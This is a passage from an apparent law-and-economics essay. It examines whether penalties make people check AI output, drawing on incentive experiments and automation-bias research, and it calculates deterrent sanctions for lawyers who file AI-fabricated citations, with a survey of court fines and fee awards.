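Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, by 1.59 standard deviations for the fixed bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one. Their effects on accuracy were about a tenth of a standard deviation, in opposite directions. Holstein and colleagues report these small differences as highly significant, using a test that gives more weight to participants with more precise results. With 60 people in each group, differences that small would be far from significant in an ordinary test. The same is true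 of the targeted bonus's gain of a quarter of a standard deviation on photographs where people outperform the AI. The experiment is strong evidence that bonuses change whether people accept the AI's answers, but only weak evidence that accuracy improves as a result.

The last row of the table suggests why. Many people with the fixed bonus chose to solve a photograph and then submitted the answer the AI had already shown them. Holstein and colleagues call this gaming, and some participants admitted to it. One described agreeing with the AI and deciding to "take the additional bonus payment". Some participants must have reached the same answer on their own, since anyone who classifies a photograph correctly will often agree with the AI. But people with the fixed bonus also got through the most photographs, which suggests they weren't thinking harder about each one.

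An employer who paid staff a bonus for certifying that they had checked a draft would probably have the same problem, because signing the certificate is much less work than checking.

### Paying for accuracy

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

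In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, one group got $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether its answer was correct. Among people who opened the chat on a puzzle where the chatbot was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything the chatbot said. Still, more than half followed its wrong answers. When the AI was faulty, the paid group got 45.5% of puzzles right, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

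Shaw and Nave changed the pay and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. The feedback may have had the larger effect, because people learned from it that the chatbot had misled them.

An earlier experiment in the series gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy with the chatbot available from 51.9% to 38.9%. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it, roughly three times in four.

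Pay made less difference in a Google DeepMind study. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Some workers did their own research, while others also saw material from an AI fact-checker. The study focused on sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, which it judged correctly only about 60% of the time. Workers in the bonus groups received an extra payment equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

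Among workers without AI help, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus made no significant difference to workers with AI help either. When the fact-checker was wrong, workers with the bonus who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than workers with the bonus but no AI. The bonus therefore did not eliminate their overreliance, though it seems to have made them work more slowly.

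### Why the results differ

The size of the incentive doesn't explain the differences, since Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay and found the least effect. The form of the payment may have mattered more. The other experiments paid for each answer separately, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment, a worker who expected to finish well below or well above the 80% threshold had little to gain from getting one more sentence right.

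Feedback is another possible explanation, since only Shaw and Nave told people after each answer whether they had been right. People learn from such feedback that the tool is unreliable, but a fine imposed months later comes too late for them to learn this before their next brief.

The most useful explanation, though, is probably that extra effort can find the error more easily in some tasks than in others. Shaw and Nave's puzzles contained everything needed to solve them. Jain and colleagues note that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that larger rewards reduced overreliance. That study used mazes, in which anyone can test the AI's route by tracing it. Judging whether a sentence is accurate may take several searches and some interpretation, and reading a fluent AI explanation can use up time that a worker would otherwise have spent checking other sources.

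Jain and colleagues' results fit this account. Among workers without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so motivated people could find some of the errors, though the difference was only just significant. Doubling pay had not eliminated overreliance among workers who saw the fact-checker's verdict, but workers who saw its search results and quotations without its reasoning or verdict showed no overreliance, with or without a bonus.

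People also need to know which answers to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking by recording how often participants opened source links and searched the web. When the display marked how uncertain the AI was about individual relations within its answer, participants clicked links on 20% of trials where the answer was wrong and 12% where it was right. Participants who saw no uncertainty display checked right and wrong answers about equally often, with no significant difference, so any extra checking a penalty prompted could be poorly targeted.

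In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that nearly all measured reliance, while far fewer measured checking. Someone who rejects an AI's answer may have looked it up, or may only have guessed differently. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants consulted other sources, so their results show that a penalty makes people use AI advice less, but not that it makes them check it.

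People don't always rely on AI too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to classify statements as true or false with the help of AI predictions. When the AI predictions had high confidence, participants would have been right more often if they had simply followed them. They put in less effort in those cases, but they also trusted their own information too much. A penalty that makes such people more suspicious of AI without getting them to check it would lead to more mistakes.

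### Accountability without money

Research on this question began in aviation, where psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other information. Pilots could miss a problem because the aid had not flagged it, or follow a wrong instruction even though their instruments contradicted it. In a flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

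*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students who used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the gap disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may have been more careful people. The experimenters may also have been able to add little accountability because pilots, much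 like lawyers, already have to answer for mistakes at work.

*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring with an AI tool, also found that telling decision makers that the system made errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, while reminding them of their own responsibility did not.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to check AI output when they expect a particular person to challenge them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. A sales and marketing lead said that even output that looked "quite correct" needed references to defend it. If this is typical, a lawyer who expects opposing counsel to look up every case has a stronger reason to check than one who knows only that sanctions exist. But these are self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

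### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also backfire. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000; draft 1998) reports the standard example, a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were collecting their children late. After four weeks of recording how many came late, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for parents more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Lateness rose at the centres with the fine. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center, it stayed at the higher level after the centres withdrew the fine.

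Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have come to see the extra time as a service they were buying. The fine may also have shown parents that nothing worse would happen. Before the fine, they could only guess how a centre might react to repeated lateness.

Either could happen with careless delegation. A firm that learns the fine for a fabricated citation is about $3,000 might treat occasional fines as a business expense, and an associate who would have been ashamed to file an unchecked brief might feel less ashamed if the office budgets for fines. A court's public reprimand is harder to treat as a price than a bill for late collection, because clients and other judges learn from it that the lawyer did something wrong.

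The day-care finding that a fine increased lateness is much more famous than its data justify. A commenter quoted on a statistics blog, in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), pointed out that lateness varied greatly between centres and that four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal at each. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves noted in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) that the original data were only weekly averages for each centre. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues revisited the finding in *Is a fine still a price?* (2020) using surveys on an online labour market, but what people say in a survey about collecting children is weak evidence of what they would do. The finding therefore still rests mainly on six day-care centres. It is a poor reason to avoid fines, though it does support making clear that a fined act is still disapproved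 of.

### From cents to a professional licence

Ten cents is trivial next to a lawyer's licence, but relative to the effort of checking, the laboratory penalty may well have been stronger than the $3,000 sanction in the earlier example. Marcoccia and colleagues paid a basic fee of about $0.40, so one wrong answer cost participants a quarter of their fee for the whole session, and they had every reason to expect the charge. With the $3,000 sanction, the expected penalty for a bad brief was only a quarter of the cost of checking it.

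These experiments did not test anything like suspension, public embarrassment or the loss of clients. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know whether larger or reputational stakes would have done more. The risk of losing a career probably has more effect than the risk of losing ten cents, but professionals already face that risk, so the relevant question for a court is what a heavier sanction would add.

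Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not vary any penalty, so it can't show whether one would have helped. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answer.

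Penalties should reduce fabricated citations more than most of the errors in these experiments, because a quick lookup exposes a fabricated citation. Checking whether a real case supports an argument requires reading it, which is more like the fact-checking task in Jain and colleagues' study, where extra pay achieved little.

The error rates suggest the opposite. The AI in these experiments was wrong very often, and in the film studies almost always. A lawyer with a good research tool may check dozens of briefs without finding an error, and staying alert through all of them is a different task from catching the mistakes of a chatbot that gets every other puzzle wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues list reliable AI as a case they have yet to test.

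## How large the penalty should be when few lapses are caught

In the film experiments, participants knew that every wrong answer would cost them money. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief probably won't be caught, so the penalty must be heavier to deter as well. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, traces the economic study of punishment to Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century and dates its revival to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later worked out much of the theory of fines, including a simple rule for how much heavier a penalty should be when most offenders escape.

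### Harm divided by the chance of detection

Let H be the harm that a bad brief does to everyone except the lawyer who filed it. If courts penalise a share p of bad briefs, a penalty of H/p makes the lawyer expect to pay p · (H/p) = H for each one. Putting H/p in place of S in the checking condition, q · p · S > c, gives

q · H > c

The lawyer then checks whenever a check prevents more harm than it costs. A judge setting this penalty must estimate H and p, but not the tool's error rate or the cost of checking, which vary between lawyers.

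In the running example, a check costs $600, courts catch 5% of bad briefs, and each bad brief costs the court and the other side $10,000. The harm divided by the chance of being caught, H/p, is therefore $200,000.

| Penalty | Expected penalty for not checking, q = 20% | Expected penalty for not checking, q = 2% | Does a $600 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $30 | $3 | No |
| $10,000 | $100 | $10 | No |
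| $200,000 | $2,000 | $200 | Only at 20% |
| $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | At both |

With a $200,000 penalty, the lawyer checks a tool that errs in one brief in five but not one that errs in one brief in fifty. This is also best for society, because a $600 check of the more accurate tool prevents only $200 of harm on average. A $10,000 penalty covers the harm in the cases that courts catch, but it doesn't make checking worthwhile for the lawyer at either error rate.

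The right penalty depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If courts catch 1% of bad briefs, H/p is $1 million, and if they catch half, it is $20,000. A rough estimate may still be good enough. At 5% detection, any penalty between $60,000 and $600,000 leads to the same two decisions in the example. However, lawyers whose tools have error rates in between would check too little or too much.

The cost of a sanctions hearing should not be divided by p, the chance that a lapse is caught. The hearing happens only when someone catches the lapse, so the lawyer should pay for it once. If the hearing accounts for $2,000 of the $10,000 in harm, the right penalty is $8,000/0.05 + $2,000, or $162,000.

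### Why rare, enormous fines fail

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated both the penalty and the chance of detection as things a society can choose. It should choose them to minimise the total cost of crime, which Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* writes as

D(O) + C(O, p) + b · p · f · O

Here O is the number of offences, D the damage they do, C the cost of catching offenders and f the penalty. The last term is the social cost of punishment. For fines, b is close to zero because the state collects what the offender pays.

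Catching people is expensive, while fining them costs society almost nothing. A court system could halve its detection effort and double its fines without changing the expected penalty. Each repetition would save additional money. In the example, courts would eventually catch perhaps one bad brief in 1,000 and fine its author $10 million.

Making up for less detection with larger fines fails partly because most people dislike large risks. Suppose a lawyer has $500,000 in savings and satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common way to model moderate risk aversion. The lawyer would pay about $12,600 to avoid a 5% chance of a $200,000 fine, but about $19,700 to avoid a 2.5% chance of a $400,000 fine, although the expected fine is $10,000 in both cases. The extra worry benefits nobody and may lead the lawyer to take excessive care or give up a useful tool. Polinsky and Shavell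 showed in 1979 that when people are risk-averse, a smaller fine with better detection can leave society better off overall. Limited wealth is another obstacle, because a fine larger than everything a person owns deters no more than a fine equal to it.

Heavy penalties can also make punishment less likely. James Andreoni argued in 1991 that judges and juries who might be mistaken want stronger proof before they impose a harsher penalty. Eighteenth-century English juries sometimes valued stolen goods just below the sum that carried the death penalty. Suppose judges penalise one bad brief in 20 when the fine is $3,000 but only one in 2,000 when it is $200,000. The heavier fine then lowers the expected penalty from $150 to $100.

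It isn't clear how far this applies to AI sanctions. *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), a federal court order, cites an Indiana case in which a magistrate judge recommended a $15,000 sanction and the district court reduced it to $6,000. The district court gave the lawyer's later effort to educate himself as its reason, so it may not have thought the larger sum too harsh.

Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, raised a different objection. If a small theft carries the maximum penalty, a thief risks nothing more by committing a large one. Economists call the incentive to stop at the lesser offence marginal deterrence. A lawyer faces a similar choice when an opponent points out a fake case and the lawyer can either admit it or lie. Suppose admitting it costs A, a failed lie costs L, and a lie fails with probability r. Lying has the lower expected cost whenever r · L < A. If half of lies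 fail and admission costs $3,000, the penalty for lying has to exceed $6,000 to make honesty cheaper. If admission costs $200,000, it has to exceed $400,000. Few lawyers could pay that, so the extra punishment would probably have to come from suspension or disbarment.

### Is certainty better than severity?

In the checking condition, doubling p has the same effect as doubling S, but research on crime suggests that p matters more in practice. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime much more reliably than a harsher sentence. Much of the evidence came from policing, where extra officers in high-crime places reduced offences. Lengthening already long prison terms seemed to deter little additional crime.

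A Danish tax experiment, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, is closer to a lawyer's situation. The tax authority wrote to some people saying it would certainly audit them, and to others saying it would audit half of their group. Both letters led people to report more income, and the threat of a guaranteed audit had the larger effect.

Severity still has some effect. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who reoffended within five years would serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found in 2009 that each extra month of remaining time reduced reoffending by about 1.3%. Making punishment more certain has not always worked either. A Hawaii programme that gave probationers a few days in jail after every violation did very well in its first trial, but a later trial with about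 1,500 probationers in four other states found little or no reduction in new arrests.

These findings apply only loosely to lawyers. An officer on a street corner makes some crimes physically harder to commit, but courts can't do the same for a brief written at home. Lawyers also have more to lose than most people who commit street crime, so the severity of a penalty may affect them more. Becker noted that certainty should matter more than severity for people who like risk, and it seems unlikely that most lawyers do.

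The finding probably carries over to lawyers for a different reason. In the running example, an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of leading to a sanction, and many people treat a risk that small as zero, so tripling the fine has no effect on them. The evidence therefore favours raising p where this is affordable, but a judge can't use it to work out how large a fine would make up for a low p.

### Flat fines

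American judges usually choose a single sum. Rodriguez lists federal Rule 11 orders against lawyers over fabricated material from June 2023 to November 2025. Of the 41 orders in the table of monetary sanctions, 31 include a fine, ranging from $250 to $7,500 with a median of $2,000. When several lawyers share the blame, the judge may divide the fine by role. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the lawyer who drafted the motions paid $3,000 and two others whose names appeared on them paid $1,000 each.

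All of these fines are far below H/p in the example. If courts catch 5% of bad briefs, a $2,000 fine would be the right size only if each bad brief did $100 of harm, which is what twenty minutes of a lawyer's time costs at $300 an hour.

Judges often set fines by looking at what other judges have imposed. *Gardner v. Combs* cites earlier fines of $1,000, $1,500 and $6,000, among others. This has the virtue of treating similar lawyers alike, but the early fines were not based on any estimate of harm or of how often lapses are caught, and following them keeps later fines close to those early amounts. In November 2026, more than three years after *Mata*, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported $3,000 sanctions from a Delaware federal court.

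Some judges have imposed larger penalties. A federal judge in Mississippi ordered a lawyer to pay more than $20,000 over fabricated citations and quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025).

### Oregon's price list

In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals reviewed other courts' sanctions and set penalties of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation or false statement of law. The court described these amounts as reasonable at least for a lawyer's apparent first offence. The lawyer in the case had filed a brief with two fabricated citations and one false statement of law, and so owed $2,000.

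A tariff is predictable and easy to apply, and the fine increases with the number of fake cases cited. But the harm isn't proportional to that number. Once the other side finds one invented case, it has to check all the other citations, so the first fake may do much of the damage while costing the lawyer only $500.

The fines are also low. In the running example, looking up every case in a brief costs $50 of the lawyer's time. With an error rate of 20% and a detection rate of 5%, each fake case that a bad brief would contain adds only $5 to the expected fine. The lookup pays for itself only if a bad brief would contain more than ten fake cases.

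The court departed from its formula within months. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (March 2026), a lawyer's brief had at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes the court's calculation that the formula gave a fine of at least $16,500. The judges thought the lawyer had played down the problem until he faced them in person, but they capped the fine at $10,000. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) reports that the judges gave him credit for his detailed explanation, his new office procedures and responding before *Ringo* came out. If lawyers came to expect such a cap, fabrications beyond it would add nothing to their fines.

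### Couvrette and the largest awards

The federal court in Oregon adopted the tariff in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. According to Vaquill, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer filed three briefs in early 2025 that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed fabricated quotations to eight real authorities. After the other side objected, he filed amended briefs that removed the fakes but kept the statements of law they had supported. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

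At Oregon's rates, the fines for the fabrications came to $15,500. Clarke thought this was not enough. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, and a lawyer who knew the fine in advance might decide that skipping the research was worth it. Clarke therefore added the defendants' legal fees of $94,704.38, which brought the total to $110,204.38. Mealey's' *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the local lawyer had failed to take a meaningful part in the case and therefore had to pay 15% of the fees.

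Clarke also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. He found that the lead plaintiff shared responsibility and had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. The lead lawyer says he never used AI. By June 2026 he had not paid the $15,500, and the court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. The plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case.

If courts made every lawyer they caught pay $110,204, skipping the check in the running example would cost about $1,100 on average, more than the $600 the check costs. But a lawyer who reads about *Couvrette* has little reason to expect a similar penalty. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes Clarke calling the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

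Before *Couvrette*, the largest award on Rodriguez's list was $85,567.75, all of it fees, in *ByoPlanet International v. Johansson* (2025). The lawyer had misused AI across four related cases, and the judge made him pay for all the time the defendants spent responding to any filing that contained fabricated material.

In October 2026, *Couvrette* was still the largest American entry in Charlotin's database, according to Vaquill. In *Whiting*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' fees. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts those fees at $26,315.09, which brings the total to about $56,000. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal judge in Alabama imposed about $47,000 in sanctions after finding that a lawyer had repeatedly and intentionally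 misled the court about his use of AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026).

A much larger candidate appears in Law Firm Newswire's *Federal Judge Orders Additional $1.6 Million in Fees in RICO Case* (2025), where the winner announced an award of $1,578,172 in fees and $93,388 in costs against an Arkansas lawyer who had used ChatGPT. Legal AI Governance, an online tracker, counts this as the largest American sanction for AI hallucinations. But most of the money probably had little to do with AI, because the award followed a racketeering judgment of more than $11 million, and a plaintiff who wins a civil racketeering case can recover legal fees anyway.

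Totals for the whole country are even less reliable. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, about 96% of it from *Couvrette* and *Whiting*. Its total for February is only $250, but a single Ohio order that month imposed $7,500, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

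### Do fee awards measure harm?

A fee award at least starts from the damage done in the case. Eight orders on Rodriguez's list specify an amount for fees or costs. The median is about $5,700, nearly three times the median fine.

In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the appellant's lawyers to pay the other side's full bill of $8,044.25. For six of the nine cases it cited, the appellant's brief gave nonexistent quotations or propositions that the cases could not plausibly support. The other side's lawyer and her assistant spent about 23 hours on the matter, mostly writing an answer to that brief, and the answer was wasted when the court struck the brief and allowed a new one. Under Oregon's tariff, six false quotations or statements of law would have cost $6,000.

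The award in *Williams* seems a fair measure of what the other side lost, but a fee award can exceed the harm. Part of the $85,567.75 in *ByoPlanet* paid for work the defendants would also have had to do in reply to an honest but weak filing. The amount also depends on the opponent's rates. The *Williams* bill works out at about $350 an hour. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports a $623,738.70 sanction based on rates of $540 to $1,237.50 an hour, in a class action that apparently had nothing to do with AI. The same fake case can therefore cost its author three times as much if the other side hired an expensive firm.

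More often, a fee award is probably too small. In the class action, the judge left out 166.7 hours that the defendants had spent seeking the sanctions. Most awards also leave out the court's own time. The Oregon Court of Appeals acknowledged that fabricated authority takes time from other people's cases, but it did not charge the lawyer for that time because it considered the fee award significant and was confident that he or she would not reoffend. This reasoning addresses specific deterrence but not the incentives of lawyers who have yet to be caught.

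*Lacey v. State Farm* is a rare case that shows the price of a decision-maker's time, because a special master, an outsider whom the court appoints and the parties pay, handled the dispute. According to Vaquill, two law firms had to pay $26,100 for the special master's fees and only $5,000 towards the other side's fees. If ordinary judges' time costs a similar amount, penalties that cover only the other side's fees may leave out most of the harm.

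The harm may also be greater in the cases that courts don't catch. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia case that Rodriguez describes, a trial court refused to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer had prepared the court's order, which relied on nonexistent cases. The wife had to appeal, and the appeals court noticed the fake cases and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. If it had missed them, she might have lost because of invented law, with no fee award to show the size of her loss.

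### The missing multiplier

Even if courts measure the harm H perfectly, a penalty equal to H is too small when most lapses go uncaught. The fees and the fine together would have to equal H/p, where p is the probability that a lapse is caught. If we treat the opponent's fees as the whole harm, we can calculate how often courts would have to catch bad briefs for each total to be right.

| Case | Fine | Opponent's fees | Detection rate at which the total equals H/p |
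|---|---|---|---|
| *Versant Funding* (2025) | $1,500 | $5,000 | 77% |
| *Jackson* (2025) | $1,000 | $6,462 | 87% |
| *ByoPlanet* (2025) | None | $85,568 | 100% |
| *Mattox* (2025) | $6,000 | $23,496 | 80% |
| *Couvrette* (2025–26) | $15,500 | $94,704 | 86% |
| *Whiting* (2026) | $30,000 | $26,315 | 47% |
| *Williams* (2026) | None | $8,044 | 100% |

Any harm not included in the fees raises these rates further. The table omits dismissals, bar referrals and lost clients, which all add to S and may outweigh the monetary sanctions. But with detection at 5%, they would have to be equivalent to about $1.8 million in *Couvrette* to make up the difference.

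Judges can't simply multiply the fees. Rule 11 limits a fee award to expenses that result directly from the breach. In *Goodyear Tire v. Haeger* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a fee award under a court's inherent power may cover only the costs that the misconduct caused. A larger award is punishment, and a court can impose it only after giving the accused lawyer procedural protections like those in a criminal case.

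A multiplier would therefore have to come from the fine. The wording of Rule 11 leaves some room for one, because it limits a sanction to what suffices to deter both the offender and others, and what suffices depends on how many offenders go uncaught. In the running example, though, the fine would have to be $190,000 on top of $10,000 in fees. None of the fines described here against lawyers for fabricated citations comes close to that.

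### Rodriguez's proposal on compensation

Rodriguez proposes a more modest change that would let judges award fees in proceedings they start themselves, and not only on an opponent's motion. Judges started the proceedings themselves in most of the listed cases. The change would also let them compensate a party other than the one that asked for the sanction.

Some judges already award money to the other side. In *Seither & Cherry*, a Michigan federal judge acknowledged that a penalty should ordinarily go to the court, but ordered $1,485 in costs for the opposing side because that side had suffered the most direct injury. Many judges may welcome clearer authority to do so. In a 2005 survey that Rodriguez cites, 55% of federal judges thought that Rule 11 should both deter and compensate.

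The change would bring sanctions closer to H and pay the people who exposed the fakes, which might also raise p. But sanctions would still be far below H/p. A typical fine and a typical fee award on Rodriguez's list add up to about $7,700. In the running example, skipping the check would then cost $77 on average, still much less than the $600 the check costs. Opponents who expect someone else to pay would also have less reason to keep their bills down, so judges would have to review the hours for padding, as they already do with other fee awards.

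### Dearer for lies and repeat offences

Courts mostly follow Stigler's advice to punish worse conduct more severely. In *Wadsworth*, the judge gave the lawyer who drafted the motions credit for honesty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, which Vaquill describes, the Fifth Circuit said that a lawyer would probably have received a sanction smaller than $2,500 if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from practising before it for six months and attributed the severity of the punishment to a repeated lack of candour.

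The fines alone don't always show the difference. The Ohio judge who imposed $7,500 in February 2026 called the breaches the "most egregious, inexplicable, and repeated" he had ever seen, according to Mealey's. But a magistrate judge recommended the same amount for a more ordinary case on Rodriguez's list. The extra punishment in Ohio came mostly from a finding of contempt and a referral for discipline.

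Higher penalties for repeat offences are harder to justify under the theory. A lawyer's second bad brief does no more harm than the first, and courts may watch a known offender more closely, which would make H/p smaller. The argument for escalation is that someone who has already paid a penalty can no longer claim not to know that AI invents cases, and that a second lapse suggests the first penalty was too small for that person.

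Judges have sometimes escalated penalties steeply. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York lawyer filed more false citations in his response to the court's show-cause order and again in a new brief. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, he argued that "only" 14 of the 60 cases he cited were hallucinations. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and told the plaintiffs to apply for fees from the lawyer. Law360 reported an order for nearly $39,000 that appears to come from this case. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) says the judge did not object to AI as a research aid but felt she "must take a stand" against repeated false citations.

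A default judgment can cost far more than any fine in this section, but the client pays for it. The client can sue the lawyer, but that takes more trouble and expense. The Oregon Court of Appeals refused to dismiss the appeal in *Williams* because dismissal would have penalized the appellant, and nothing suggested that the appellant had encouraged the use of fake authority. Barring a lawyer from the court puts more of the burden on the lawyer. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* reports that a Mississippi federal judge found four lawyers at fault, fined two of them and barred those two from her district for two years. A bankruptcy court had caught one of the four earlier that year.

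Escalating penalties work only if the second judge knows about the first offence. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, which Rodriguez lists, a Pennsylvania federal judge made a lawyer attach the sanctions order whenever he entered a new case. An Arizona judge made another lawyer send her sanctions order to every judge hearing one of her cases. Most of the orders on the list have no such requirement, so a lawyer who works in several courts could pass for a first offender more than once.

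## Catching more lapses, and rewarding those who report their own

Courts can also make skipping the check more expensive by catching more bad briefs. In the running example, where a check costs $600 and a bad brief does $10,000 of harm to others, the penalty needed to deter carelessness falls quickly as detection improves.

| Probability of detection | Break-even sanction, q = 20% | Break-even sanction, q = 2% | Harm divided by p |
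|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| 25% | $12,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $6,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 90% | $3,300 | $33,000 | $11,100 |

If 90% of errors were caught, the $3,000 that American lawyers typically pay would almost be enough to deter them from skipping checks on a tool that errs in one brief in five. An unchecked brief would lead to a sanction 18% of the time instead of 1%, which is much harder to ignore.

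### Who finds the fake cases

The opposing lawyer, the judge's law clerk and the judge can each catch a fabricated citation, and any of them may now use software to look for it. Opponents found the fakes in *Mata* and in *Flycatcher*. In *Flycatcher*, they told the court about 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association.

In other cases the court found the errors itself. The Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the *Whiting* briefs, excluding anything that could have been a typo. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the Hennepin County District Court in Minneapolis discovered several nonexistent cases when it looked up the key authorities to read them. Judges tend to write "the court" or "we" for work their clerks may have done, so the record rarely shows whether a judge or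 a clerk made the discovery.

Occasionally the filer's own side finds the problem. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration lawyer preparing for oral argument noticed that two cases in his firm's brief were wrong. The government had already answered that brief without mentioning them.

Opposing lawyers also missed the fakes in *Nuvola* and in two appeals discussed below, *Noland* and *Dec*. These four cases show that an opponent may answer a brief without looking up the cases it cites, but four are too few to estimate how often this happens. In *Dec*, the fakes supported a standard of review that nobody disputed, so neither side had much reason to check them.

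### Why opponents look too little

A lawyer who checks the other side's citations does all the work but gets only part of the benefit. Exposing a fake citation may help win the motion. It also keeps the court from relying on invented law and makes other lawyers more afraid of being caught, but the lawyer who found the fake gains nothing from those two effects.

In *Nuvola*, the plaintiff's lawyer told the judge he hadn't thought he needed to check the citations because he had the winning argument. He was right about the argument, since the judge rejected the other side's motion. For his client, skipping the check may have been a sensible way to save effort.

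Suppose the lookup costs the opponent $50. If one brief in five contains a fake, looking pays when finding one is worth more than $250 to the opponent's side. If only one brief in fifty contains a fake, finding one must be worth more than $2,500. Successful deterrence therefore weakens this kind of detection, because opponents have less reason to look for fakes as they become rarer.

Confirming that a case doesn't exist also takes longer than confirming that it does, because one failed search proves little. In *Williams v. Honl*, the other side's lawyer told the Oregon Court of Appeals that she had spent time searching for nonexistent quotations, rereading cases for propositions they didn't contain, and doing more research to check her own understanding of the law. The court quoted a Mississippi federal judge's remark that one party "can create a fake legal brief at the click of a button",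 while the opponent and the court have to work through every name and citation.

### Paying the finders and refusing the others

Fee awards give opposing lawyers more reason to check filings for AI errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Before This Court, Artificial Intelligence Is Optional. Actual Intelligence Is Mandatory* (2025) describes *Mattox*, in which lawyers had to pay the other side's fees after filing eleven documents with fabricated or erroneous law. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports an Alabama order for more than $55,000 to cover the time opposing counsel spent dealing with AI fabrications.

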